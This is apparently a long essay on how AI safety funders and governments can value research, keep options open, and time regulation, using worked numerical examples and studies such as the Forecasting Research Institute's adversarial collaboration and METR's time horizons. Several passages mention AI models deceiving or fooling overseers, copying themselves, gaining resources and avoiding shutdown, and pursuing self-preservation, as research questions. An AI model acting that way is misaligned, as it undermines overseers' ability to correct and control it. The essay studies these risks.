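A funder can also lose the option of switching to a line of research if nobody keeps working on it. The figure of 7.7 assumes that B still has competent researchers when the funder wants to move there. If they have all left, a funder who learns that alignment is hard can only stay with C, and the expected total falls to 6.7. Giving B a tenth of the first half would lower the expected total by at most 0.29 points, even if that tenth produced no useful results. Giving B less than its critical mass is a waste for a funder who chooses only once, but a funder who will choose again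 may have good reason to keep a few people working on B, provided the group could grow quickly when needed.

Flexibility also has no value if the funder won't learn anything. Fisher makes this point about postponed investments, and the OECD lists the opportunity to gather information as a necessary condition, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If the crux is still unresolved after the first half, starting with C and then moving to A yields 5.9 points, compared with 6.0 from choosing A throughout. Because C is worth only 0.1 points less than A in the first half, a 10% chance of resolving the crux in time is enough to make C the better start. If C were worth a full point less, that chance would have to be over 90%.

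Being able to undo a choice is valuable only if the funder also acts on what it learns. Suppose there is a 30% chance that decisive evidence arrives and a 30% chance that the funder's board would change course because of it. The chance of both is 9%, which is too low for starting with C to keep its advantage. Boards have many reasons not to change course, including promises to grantees, loyalty to staff and reluctance to admit a mistake. A funder that knows it will never close a programme should choose its first one as if the choice were permanent.

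### Are research programmes easier to stop than to start?

On one view, a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A funder can end one by not renewing the grant, while building a good team takes years. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that governments need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways of testing models. If this is right, funders should start new lines of research early and shouldn't worry much about being unable to end them. They should be more careful about closing lines, since they may not be able to reopen them in time.

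The history of nuclear power suggests the opposite. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) recounts that early heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the developers of nuclear submarines chose light water, and private companies then invested in the same design for power stations. Light-water reactors improved while the alternatives fell behind, and by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, light water was almost universal, with Canada the exception.

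Gans's model shows how this can happen even when every scientist chooses sensibly. Two technologies start level, and scientists divide equally between them. If only one technology improves, more than half of the scientists work on it in the next period, although they are free to choose either. The leading technology can earn more whether or not its rival improves, while the rival can at best catch up. Returning to the rival becomes steadily harder.

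Lock-in isn't inevitable, though. Gans also describes how governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, even though the substitutes were more expensive at first. Regulation stimulated research that improved them.

The two views largely concern different things, the first being how easily a project can be stopped and the second how hard it is to move a whole field. The Manhattan Project could change course quickly because it had a single chain of command, which AI safety lacks. A philanthropist can stop funding line A at any time, but companies will continue the work because it improves their products. Line B has few other supporters, so closing a programme there may be irreversible.

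Gans argues that society can insure itself by investing more in the leading technology, as well as by keeping neglected alternatives alive. The extra investment is meant to make the technology's benefits outweigh its harms even if the harms prove real. This is a reasonable argument for some products, but it doesn't help in the running example, because A is worth nothing if alignment is hard, however much the funder spends on it.

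### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should keep their options open, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses mean it will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later.

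They want developers to report safety information to government and publish the less sensitive parts. They also want independent audits, whistleblower protection, more government testing of models, stronger defences against theft, and far more technical experts in public service. They favour conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs.

Deregulation can close off options too. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. One version of the ban would have lasted ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed it because Congress probably would not have reversed it or passed federal rules to fill the gap.

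Most of these measures impose little burden and would be useful in many scenarios. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. A better-informed government can make better decisions whether it ends up regulating a lot or very little. Postponing binding rules is the more doubtful part of the strategy.

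People who want strict rules now can use the same theory to argue the opposite. In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, the irreversible step is developing the land, so option value favours restraint. Winter and Bullock are mainly worried that regulation will be hard to reverse. A law can outlast its purpose, but the web version of *Radical Optionality* acknowledges that some risks from AI may also be impossible to reverse once they appear. Which mistake to guard against depends on how bad each would be, and on whether governments would get a warning in time.

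The case for waiting depends heavily on how likely a clear warning is. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that AI is on course for a catastrophe costing 100 units, and that strict rules would prevent it at a cost of 3 units. Waiting is better than adopting the rules now only if the chance of a clear warning, early enough to act on, is above about 72%. If the government could repeal the rules halfway through once AI proved safe, the required chance would rise to about 86%. Building government capacity makes a usable warning more likely, which is a strong argument for it. But someone who thinks the chance of such a warning is only 50% should want the rules as well.

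Winter and Bullock give several replies. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, personal computers soon made a 1992 American law on home taping obsolete. Restricting AI in democracies might only leave its development to authoritarian states. The benefits of AI might be as large as the risks, since it could help prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. They admit the rule is rough, and it seems particularly weak here because they also assume that AI may be as transformative as the industrial revolution.

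The essay's last argument is that stricter proposals have no realistic chance in the near future, so even people who want them should support radical optionality in the meantime. This is a persuasive case for building capacity, which supporters of strict rules would need anyway. But the judgement about what is realistic may soon be out of date. In July 2026, three months after the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded American body to vet frontier models before release, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute.

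Critics who want no new rules worry instead that a government able to regulate will find reasons to do so. In a shorter article on the proposal, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers. He and Winter reply that most of their measures only gather information, that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that an unprepared government would probably regulate worse in a crisis.

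They leave wider emergency powers off their list because those powers could be abused. They think the US government has already misused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Giving a government more options can make the public worse off if the government uses them badly. The option value formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that whoever holds the option always picks the better result.

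Government capacity can also disappear. The Biden-era reporting rule never took effect because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A commenter on Bullock's article says a June 2026 Supreme Court decision ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, and that this will make it harder to build an expert staff there. Spending heavily for several years therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will have the expertise when it needs it.

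The two halves of the strategy are best judged separately. The case for building capacity is good on almost any view of the risks, unless one deeply distrusts the government concerned. The case for postponing binding rules depends on getting a timely warning and acting on it, and Winter and Bullock offer much less support for this half.

### Adopting AI while learning about its risks

Economists have studied the closely related question of how quickly society should adopt AI while still finding out how harmful it is. Their models reach different conclusions mainly because of different assumptions about how people learn.

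*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can replace an old technology with one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors would be unable to switch back. A disaster becomes less likely the longer society goes without one. In the model, a sector should switch when the extra output per year exceeds the yearly chance of disaster multiplied by the chance of getting stuck and the loss from getting stuck.

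For instance, suppose a sector would gain 2 units a year by switching, with a 1% yearly chance of disaster and a 50% chance of getting stuck. It should switch only if the loss from getting stuck would be less than 400 units. That limit rises to 1,600 units once enough years without a disaster have reduced the yearly chance to 0.25%. The most dangerous uses therefore come last, and under reasonable conditions adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

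Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If the damage grows with the technology's power, getting stuck with a faster-improving technology is worse. And when the long-run gains are very large, a short delay matters little. The version published in 2024 limits this result to cases where the damage is large. Private companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage.

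The model assumes that society learns equally fast however little it uses AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens if people can discover the harms only by using it. Say that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods but causes damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and that second-period results count for 90% as much. With nothing to learn, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use would reveal the truth and society could then withdraw the technology, it should adopt AI at any chance up to about 39%. At 30%, it would expect to lose 0.2 units in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a sign in this threshold that contradicts the payoffs in the model. The 39% comes from the payoffs.)

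If society can't withdraw AI, a partial trial can be best under the same payoffs. With a 20% chance of harm, society should start with about 69% of full use. With a 26% chance, it should start with about 47%, although it would adopt none if it could learn nothing from the trial. With a 30% chance, it should not adopt AI at all.

If laboratory tests can reveal the harms of AI before it is adopted, and adoption is irreversible, even an optimist has a reason to wait. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an article in Economic Policy about Gans's work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on being able to learn about the harms during it.

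This gives research funders another reason to support evaluation. Better tests make a pause more useful and reduce the need to discover harms by releasing a system. Gans thinks improving laboratory learning would be worthwhile, but warns that laboratories can miss harms that arise from how people respond to a technology. Learning by using AI has a more serious limit, because society has to survive the first harm to learn from it. Gans mostly considers familiar harms such as lost jobs and misinformation, so the argument for faster adoption shouldn't be applied to a possible loss of control.

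In both models, the public authority knows as much as the industry. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead assume that the developer learns privately, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover or how quickly. The developer also wants to go further than the regulator would. They find that the policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed charge to enter, no further tax on research and development, and a hard limit on how far the developer may go.

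The freedom below the limit is useful because a developer who discovers serious danger has no artificial reason to continue. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each period without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident, enough to continue but not enough to convince a regulator with the same evidence. A constant-rate tax doesn't solve this problem, and under it the regulator's worst-case losses can be unlimited. If the regulator is also learning, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change.

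This model supports part of Winter and Bullock's argument, since a regulator needs expertise to know when to move the limit. But the model has a binding limit from the beginning, which matters most when the developer knows far more than the government and disasters arrive without much warning. The result shares maximin's problem with far-fetched worst cases, and it depends on a regulator who can enforce the limit. Winter and Bullock's conditional rules could work similarly if they took effect automatically at a capability level fixed in advance, but they would offer much less protection if officials first had to agree that the danger was real.

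## How much is it worth to resolve a crux?

Funders can wait for evidence about a crux or pay people to look for it. Those people then have less time for the research lines themselves, so a funder needs to know how much an answer would improve its choice. Decision theorists call that improvement the value of information.

### What a perfect answer is worth

Perfect information would settle a crux for certain. Its value is the difference between what a funder can expect with the answer and without it:

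value of perfect information = E[the best line's result in the true state] − the highest expected value of any one line

In the running example, a funder who knew that alignment was tractable would choose line A (improving current training methods) and get 10 points. One who knew that it was hard would choose line B (new methods) and get 9. Before learning the answer, the funder can therefore expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points. Without it, the best choice is A, at 6.0, so perfect knowledge of alignment difficulty is worth 3.6 points. (The earlier option value of 1.8 points came from the same formula, applied to half the budget.)

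All of this gain comes from the 40% chance that alignment is hard. If it is tractable, the funder would have made the same choice without the answer.

The 3.6 points are an upper limit, because no real study of alignment difficulty can be worth more than certainty. The limit is lower for a funder who is already confident. At a 90% probability that alignment is tractable, certainty adds only 0.9 points. The limit is also lower for a funder with an option that does well whether or not alignment is tractable. If line C (evaluation and monitoring) were worth 9 points in both cases, the funder would choose C, and certainty would add only 0.6 points.

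### What a fallible test is worth

Real studies are sometimes wrong. To value one, the funder works out the best choice after each possible result and averages over the results:

value of a study = E[the highest expected value of any line, given the result] − the highest expected value without the study

Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether alignment is tractable or hard.

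- The result is "tractable" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The probability that alignment is tractable then rises from 60% to about 86%, and the funder chooses A, now worth 8.6 points.
- The result is "hard" with probability 44%. The probability that alignment is tractable then falls to about 27%, and the funder chooses B, now worth 6.8 points.

The average is 7.8 points, so the test adds 1.8, half as much as certainty would. If results are proportional to effort, a test that takes a share s of all effort leaves the funder with (1 − s) × 7.8 points. That is more than 6.0 as long as the test takes less than about 23% of the effort. Other levels of accuracy give these values:

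| How often the test is right | Best line after a "hard" result | Expected value | Gain | Most effort worth spending on it |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | A | 6.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | C | 6.2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 70% | B | 6.9 | 0.9 | 13% |
| 80% | B | 7.8 | 1.8 | 23% |
| 90% | B | 8.7 | 2.7 | 31% |
| 100% | B | 9.6 | 3.6 | 38% |

A test that is right between 50% and about 53% of the time is worth nothing, because the funder would choose A whatever the result. Even after a "hard" result, the probability that alignment is tractable would still be above 57%, the point below which the funder switches from A to C.

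Like option value, the value of a study can't be negative as long as the funder knows how accurate the study is. If a funder believes a test is right 80% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time, they will switch to B after every "hard" result. They can then expect about 5.6 points, which is less than with no test.

These figures also depend on the 60% probability, which the funder may not trust. If the funder can only place the probability between 40% and 70%, the 80% test adds between 0.9 and 2.3 points, and it is worth running throughout that range if it takes less than about 11% of the effort. The best research line changes twice over the same range. So a funder who is unsure of the probabilities can have a stronger case for funding the test than for choosing any particular line.

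### Four conditions for a useful study

A study is worth paying for only if it could change a decision. For the funder at 90%, the test that is right 80% of the time is worthless, because a "hard" result would lower the probability only to 69%, and A would still be the best choice. The easiest way to check is to write down, before paying for a study, what one would do after each possible result. If the plans are all the same, the funder has no practical reason to buy the study, however interesting it may be.

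The study must also have a possible result that is clearly more likely in one state than in the other. For the funder at 60%, a result justifies a move to C only if it is at least 1.125 times as likely when alignment is hard as when it isn't. A move to B requires a ratio of at least 1.8.

Striking demonstrations can fail this condition. Suppose researchers try to train a small model to deceive its overseers, and would succeed 90% of the time if alignment is hard and 85% of the time if it is tractable. Success would lower the probability that alignment is tractable only from 60% to about 59%. A search that usually finds nothing can be much more useful. Suppose researchers look for a failure that never occurs when alignment is tractable, and would find it 30% of the time when alignment is hard. They have an 88% chance of finding nothing, but the search is still worth about 1.1 points because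 finding the failure would show that alignment is hard.

Results also have to arrive in time. If half the effort has already gone into A when the result comes in, the funder can redirect only the other half, and the gain from the 80% test falls from 1.8 points to 0.9.

Finally, the people who decide have to believe the result. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, the gain halves again, to 0.45 points, and the test is worth at most about 7% of the effort instead of 23%. Different people find different evidence convincing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes a Forecasting Research Institute project, reports that sceptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their views after real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities. A theorem about alignment could therefore distinguish perfectly between the states and still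 not change a sceptical board's mind.

### How health-research funders do it

The ten largest public and philanthropic funders of health research spent $37.1 billion in 2013, according to *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*. Health economists have developed a procedure for deciding which studies are worth funding. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) describes it step by step.

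Analysts first build a model that predicts the costs and health effects of the available treatments, and give every uncertain quantity in it a range of values with probabilities. A computer then draws a value for each quantity, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. Each run predicts the costs and health effects if the drawn values are the true ones. Analysts must include an uncertain quantity even if they have no data on it, because leaving it out amounts to treating it as known.

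Fenwick and colleagues illustrate the next step with three treatments and five runs. Treatment Y is best on average, with a net benefit of 13 units of health per patient, but one of the others is better in three of the five runs. Someone who could choose the best treatment in each run would average 15 units, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. If 100 patients a year face this choice for five years, the total is 943 units after discounting the later years, or about $47 million at $50,000 per unit. No study of this choice could be worth more than that, so the analysts stop if the research would cost more.

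If further research would cost less than resolving all the uncertainty is worth, analysts identify which uncertain quantities matter most by calculating the value of knowing each one, or each group of related ones, for certain. Then they compare specific studies, which only reduce the uncertainty. For each combination of sample size, length and measurements, they subtract the study's cost from the expected value of its information. They choose the design with the largest difference, or none if every difference is negative. The cost includes the harm to participants who receive the worse treatment during the study.

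AI safety funders could copy the practice of valuing a study by its benefit to everyone who would use the answer. A test that is right 80% of the time and takes 5% of the field's effort is well worth running for the field as a whole. But it would take half the budget of a funder with a tenth of the field's resources, and that funder could justify at most 23% of its budget if it counted only the benefit to its own choices. Funders therefore have a good reason to share the cost of such studies and publish the results.

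How long an answer remains useful is harder to estimate. According to Fenwick and colleagues, published analyses tend to assume one year and then 10 to 20 years, with no clear justification, although the choice can greatly affect the value. An answer about today's AI models could become outdated when the next design appears.

Health funders seldom use these calculations. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks*, a review of how such networks and funders choose trials, found that more than two-thirds relied on interpretive methods, such as asking patients and doctors to agree on priorities, and only a small proportion on quantitative ones. There have been pilot projects in Britain and the United States. In one, described in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018), researchers used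 a simplified model to estimate the value of nine trials proposed to SWOG, an American cancer research group. They gave the estimates to the 12 committee members who score proposals and decide which ones go to the National Cancer Institute for funding.

Fenwick and colleagues say these calculations are little used partly because they have a reputation for being complex, being hard to interpret, and missing important uncertainties. They accept that no analysis can include surprises nobody has thought of. In AI safety, where the entries in the table are guesses, the calculation is probably more useful for rejecting studies that would not be worth doing even on generous assumptions than for choosing between two good ones.

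Health economists have also compared the value of new evidence with the value of getting people to act on what they already know. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* describes how to estimate results under each combination of current or perfect information and current or perfect uptake. If AI developers are already ignoring good evidence, persuading them to use it may be a better investment than another study.

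### Ranking several cruxes

A funder can rank cruxes by calculating the value of resolving each one while the others stay open. Fenwick and colleagues warn that the most uncertain quantity is not necessarily the most valuable to study, because its value depends on whether learning it could change the decision.

Suppose the funder in the running example also thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives late, every research line achieves 50% more than the table shows, and if it arrives early, 50% less. The funder is more uncertain about timelines than about alignment difficulty, and the expected value of choosing A is 9 points if AI arrives late and 3 if it arrives early. But A is the best line in either case, so knowing when AI will arrive is worth nothing to the funder.

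Timelines become a crux if they affect the lines differently. Suppose instead that A and C do equally well either way, while B achieves nothing if AI arrives early and twice as much as in the table if it arrives late. A funder who knew the timeline would choose A if AI arrives early and B if it arrives late, and could expect 7.2 points, so knowing the timeline is worth 1.2 points. Knowing alignment difficulty is still worth 3.6. These values can't simply be added, because one answer already provides some of the gain from the other, so knowing both is worth 4.4 rather than 4.8.

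The ranking must also account for how much effort each study takes and how accurate it is. In this version of the example, a timelines study that is right 80% of the time adds only 0.36 points, a fifth of what an equally accurate alignment study adds. But if the timelines study takes 1% of all effort and the alignment study takes 20%, the funder does slightly better by funding the timelines study, with 6.3 points compared with 6.2. A crux that is very valuable to resolve may be a poor subject for research if nobody knows how to study it without a lot of effort.

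### Should alignment difficulty come first?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century* (2022) that the difficulty of alignment is central to strategy, because some actions help if alignment is hard and do damage if it is not, while others do the opposite. Given good arguments that alignment would be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and on getting developers and governments to coordinate. Given good arguments that it would not be very hard, funders could help the developers or countries most likely to act wisely to move faster. Each policy tends to undermine the other, so a funder who doesn't know how hard alignment will be has reason to avoid both.

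Options like these make information more valuable. Suppose the funder in the running example could also help careful developers move faster, which would be worth 15 points if alignment is tractable and −20 if it is hard. The expected value of this option is only 1.0, so an uncertain funder would not choose it. But a funder who knew that alignment was tractable would, which raises the value of perfect information from 3.6 points to 6.6.

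Another argument is that measuring how hard alignment is may be much easier than solving it. One possible measure is the number of years it would take to build general AI if everyone waited until they were more than 95% confident it was safe, divided by the number it will take on the present course. People who think alignment is trivial expect a ratio of about 1, while pessimists take seriously the possibility that it is 2 or more. Researchers might be able to tell which view is closer to the truth without knowing how to align an AI system. They could turn the two views into conflicting predictions about small systems, or deliberately try to produce the failures that pessimists fear, such as good behaviour that breaks down in unfamiliar situations. Clear evidence that alignment is hard could also persuade developers and governments to coordinate, which private conviction can't do.

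This argument is plausible but incomplete. The reasons for failure might appear in small systems, or only in systems about as capable as their overseers. In the second case, researchers could study small systems for years and get the same results whether alignment was tractable or hard. Deliberately producing a failure shows only that it is possible, which most people on both sides of the debate may already accept.

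Earlier searches for decisive tests are not encouraging. Karnofsky wrote that he could not easily name even a hypothetical experimental result that would substantially change his view of how hard alignment is. Attempts to find predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagreed had also achieved little. As a naive first attempt at an experiment, he suggested training a language model to give answers that hurried raters consider helpful, honest and harmless, then having more careful raters check it. If the careful raters also approved, that would be some evidence that the model had learned to behave well and not just to fool raters. But a model that had learned to fool raters might fool the careful ones too. Karnofsky advised writing down such objections, designing another experiment that answers them, and repeating the process.

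It would be a mistake to conclude that no decisive test exists. Karnofsky knew of fewer than ten people who were highly focused on the question or likely to produce noticeable insights about it within a year or so, so the search had hardly begun. Another obstacle he mentioned, that models might not be capable enough for the relevant experiments, is smaller now than it was in 2022. (For experiments that researchers can't yet run, he proposed paying forecasters to predict the results.)

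Looking for a test also takes much less effort than running one. Suppose the search takes 1% of all effort, and any test it finds takes another 10% and is right 80% of the time. The search is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 6% chance of finding a test. Failed attempts by a handful of people don't rule out a chance that high.

The strongest objection to a separate programme is that ordinary safety research also provides information. Researchers can solve the easier problems, move on to harder ones, and judge how hard the whole problem is from their rate of progress. Karnofsky expects the picture to become clearer as research and AI advance, though he thinks it could stay ambiguous for a long time. A funder should count only what a dedicated study would add. If ordinary research will give the right answer 65% of the time anyway, the 80% test adds 1.35 points instead of 1.8, and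 is worth at most 17% of the effort.

Judging by the rate of progress works only if researchers can tell which problems they have solved, and if no single missing piece separates the easy problems from the hard ones. For example, a developer can make today's models behave by having people check far more of their output than anyone could check in future. That would look like progress on alignment but provide very little evidence about systems that people can't supervise.

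Alignment difficulty is probably the most valuable of the five cruxes to resolve, since it affects both the choice of research and the choice between slowing down and speeding up. That justifies a serious search for experiments that could show how difficult alignment is, but not yet moving a large share of researchers to the question. Nobody can say how well a study would answer it until someone has designed the study.

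### Scoring questions by how much they would move forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make the search for informative questions more systematic. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that would greatly raise that probability and was at least 10% likely to happen by an earlier date, such as 2030. Next, they asked what later event would raise the probability further if the first had happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram of events and how much each would change the forecast for 2100.

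The researchers turned these answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to judge later. One question is whether an AI system will take important decisions away from people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

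A question's score is the expected size of the change in a forecast:

score = P(yes) × change after yes + P(no) × change after no

The change is a standard statistical measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecast that moves from u to v, it is:

v log(v/u) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − u))

Finally, McCaslin and colleagues divide the score by the largest possible score, which would come from learning for certain whether extinction will happen. The result is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that answering the question is expected to remove.

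For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 5%, but raise their estimate to 23% if an event with a 10% chance of happening occurred, and lower it to 3% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 12% of their uncertainty on average. If the event had only a 1% chance of happening but would still raise their estimate to 23%, learning the answer would remove only about 1%, so the question would be much less worth asking.

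The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative. Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The websites' questions were not chosen to be informative, so they were easy to beat, and the scores come from eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. These people were also predicting how they would change their minds, and they may not change them as predicted.

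Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. The best question from the websites, on whether OpenAI would solve superintelligence alignment, scored 0.3%. The top question is not much use to a research funder, because research can't resolve it and the funder would need to act before such a disaster happened.

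Experts and superforecasters also seemed to value different questions. Both learned a lot from questions about concrete harm, but the experts cared more about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues therefore propose a second score, which measures how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if they expect the answer to increase their disagreement. A funder who needs to convince a divided board should look for questions that score high on this second measure.

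Neither score measures how much an answer would improve a decision. For a funder who is 90% sure that alignment is tractable, the test that is right 80% of the time removes about 22% of the uncertainty about alignment difficulty. That is more than three times the best score in the study, which measured uncertainty about extinction instead. But the funder would choose line A whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to them. Someone who uses this method to choose research should therefore start with the questions that score well and keep only those whose answers would change where money or people go.

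## Which studies have moved the cruxes, and by how much?

Several studies already bear on the cruxes, and we know how forecasters or developers reacted to some of them. To be useful, a result must be able to change a decision, be more likely in one state of the world than in another, arrive in time, and convince the people who decide. The studies meet these conditions to very different degrees. We also need to report changes in forecasts separately from changes in work, because someone can revise a probability and carry on working exactly as before.

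### An eight-week argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years) above 10%.

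The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for cruxes. By the end, both groups could accurately list the other group's best arguments.

The forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the direction of their movement depends on the choice of average. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six credited the political and public response to AI that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out, so the discussions themselves may have changed very few minds.

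After the earlier tournament, some people suggested that the two sides disagreed because they had never properly engaged with each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is moderate evidence against that, and a good reason not to fund more debates of the same kind. One commenter on it thinks that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument is not good enough. Another suggests that concerned people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the past.

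The superforecasters' record on AI weakens the first comment somewhat. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found they had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. The experts had also badly underestimated progress.

### What the two sides said would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants gave ten minutes each to 33 of the questions and about an hour each to four more. The table shows median answers to a few of them, with "risk" meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100:

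| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
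| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The question about evaluators did more than any other to bring the two sides together. The median pair of opponents expected its answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or roughly 5%. If evaluators found the abilities they were testing for, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group a little, because years would have passed without those abilities appearing.

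Arithmetic partly explains why the expected changes are so small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Anyone that confident has to expect most evidence to leave their estimate about the same.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. No experiment can settle that directly, but that finding suggests that a funder who wants a result to be believed should involve people the audience already trusts. Apart from that question, the two groups' top fives did not overlap. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Solving alignment would cut the concerned group's forecast to 2% and leave the sceptics'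 unchanged.

Some popular subjects were not useful cruxes. The median participant on either side would not have changed their forecast after learning that US growth had averaged 4%, that the government had made testing compulsory before release, or that four peer-reviewed studies had demonstrated AI models pursuing goals such as self-preservation. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations were not very difficult to produce.

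The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause at least one of a group of very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, so speed was one of their main disagreements.

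It is less clear that their disagreement should affect what anyone does. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high. One participant saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. For someone who thinks this way, as for Erdil and Kokotajlo, the disagreement matters for choosing research but not for deciding whether to act.

With 11 people on each side, only a few of the rankings are reliable. The most useful part of the study may be the participants' predictions about their own future opinions. AI agents have since hacked real organisations, which is close to the sort of real-world demonstration sceptics said would impress them. Asking the same 22 people again would take little effort and would show whether they can predict what changes their minds.

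### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the steps.

METR first assembles software and research tasks, which in the original version took a person between one second and 16 hours. It times people with relevant expertise on them, then runs each AI model about eight times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is:

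P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If k were 1, a model with that horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 28 minutes and 19% of tasks that take eight hours, so a 110-minute horizon doesn't mean a model can be trusted with two hours of work.

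Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and possibly faster from 2024. The result held up reasonably well when METR revised its tasks and software. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the new estimates for 14 models fall within the earlier margins of error.

The measurement is useful evidence about timelines because METR can repeat it with each new model, and it would have shown a slowdown if there had been one. It is less informative about when AI could replace researchers, because someone has to decide what horizon would be long enough, and the original tasks were all in software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but often with weaker data.

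### What forecasters did with the measurements

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked panelists in the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. The scale goes up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

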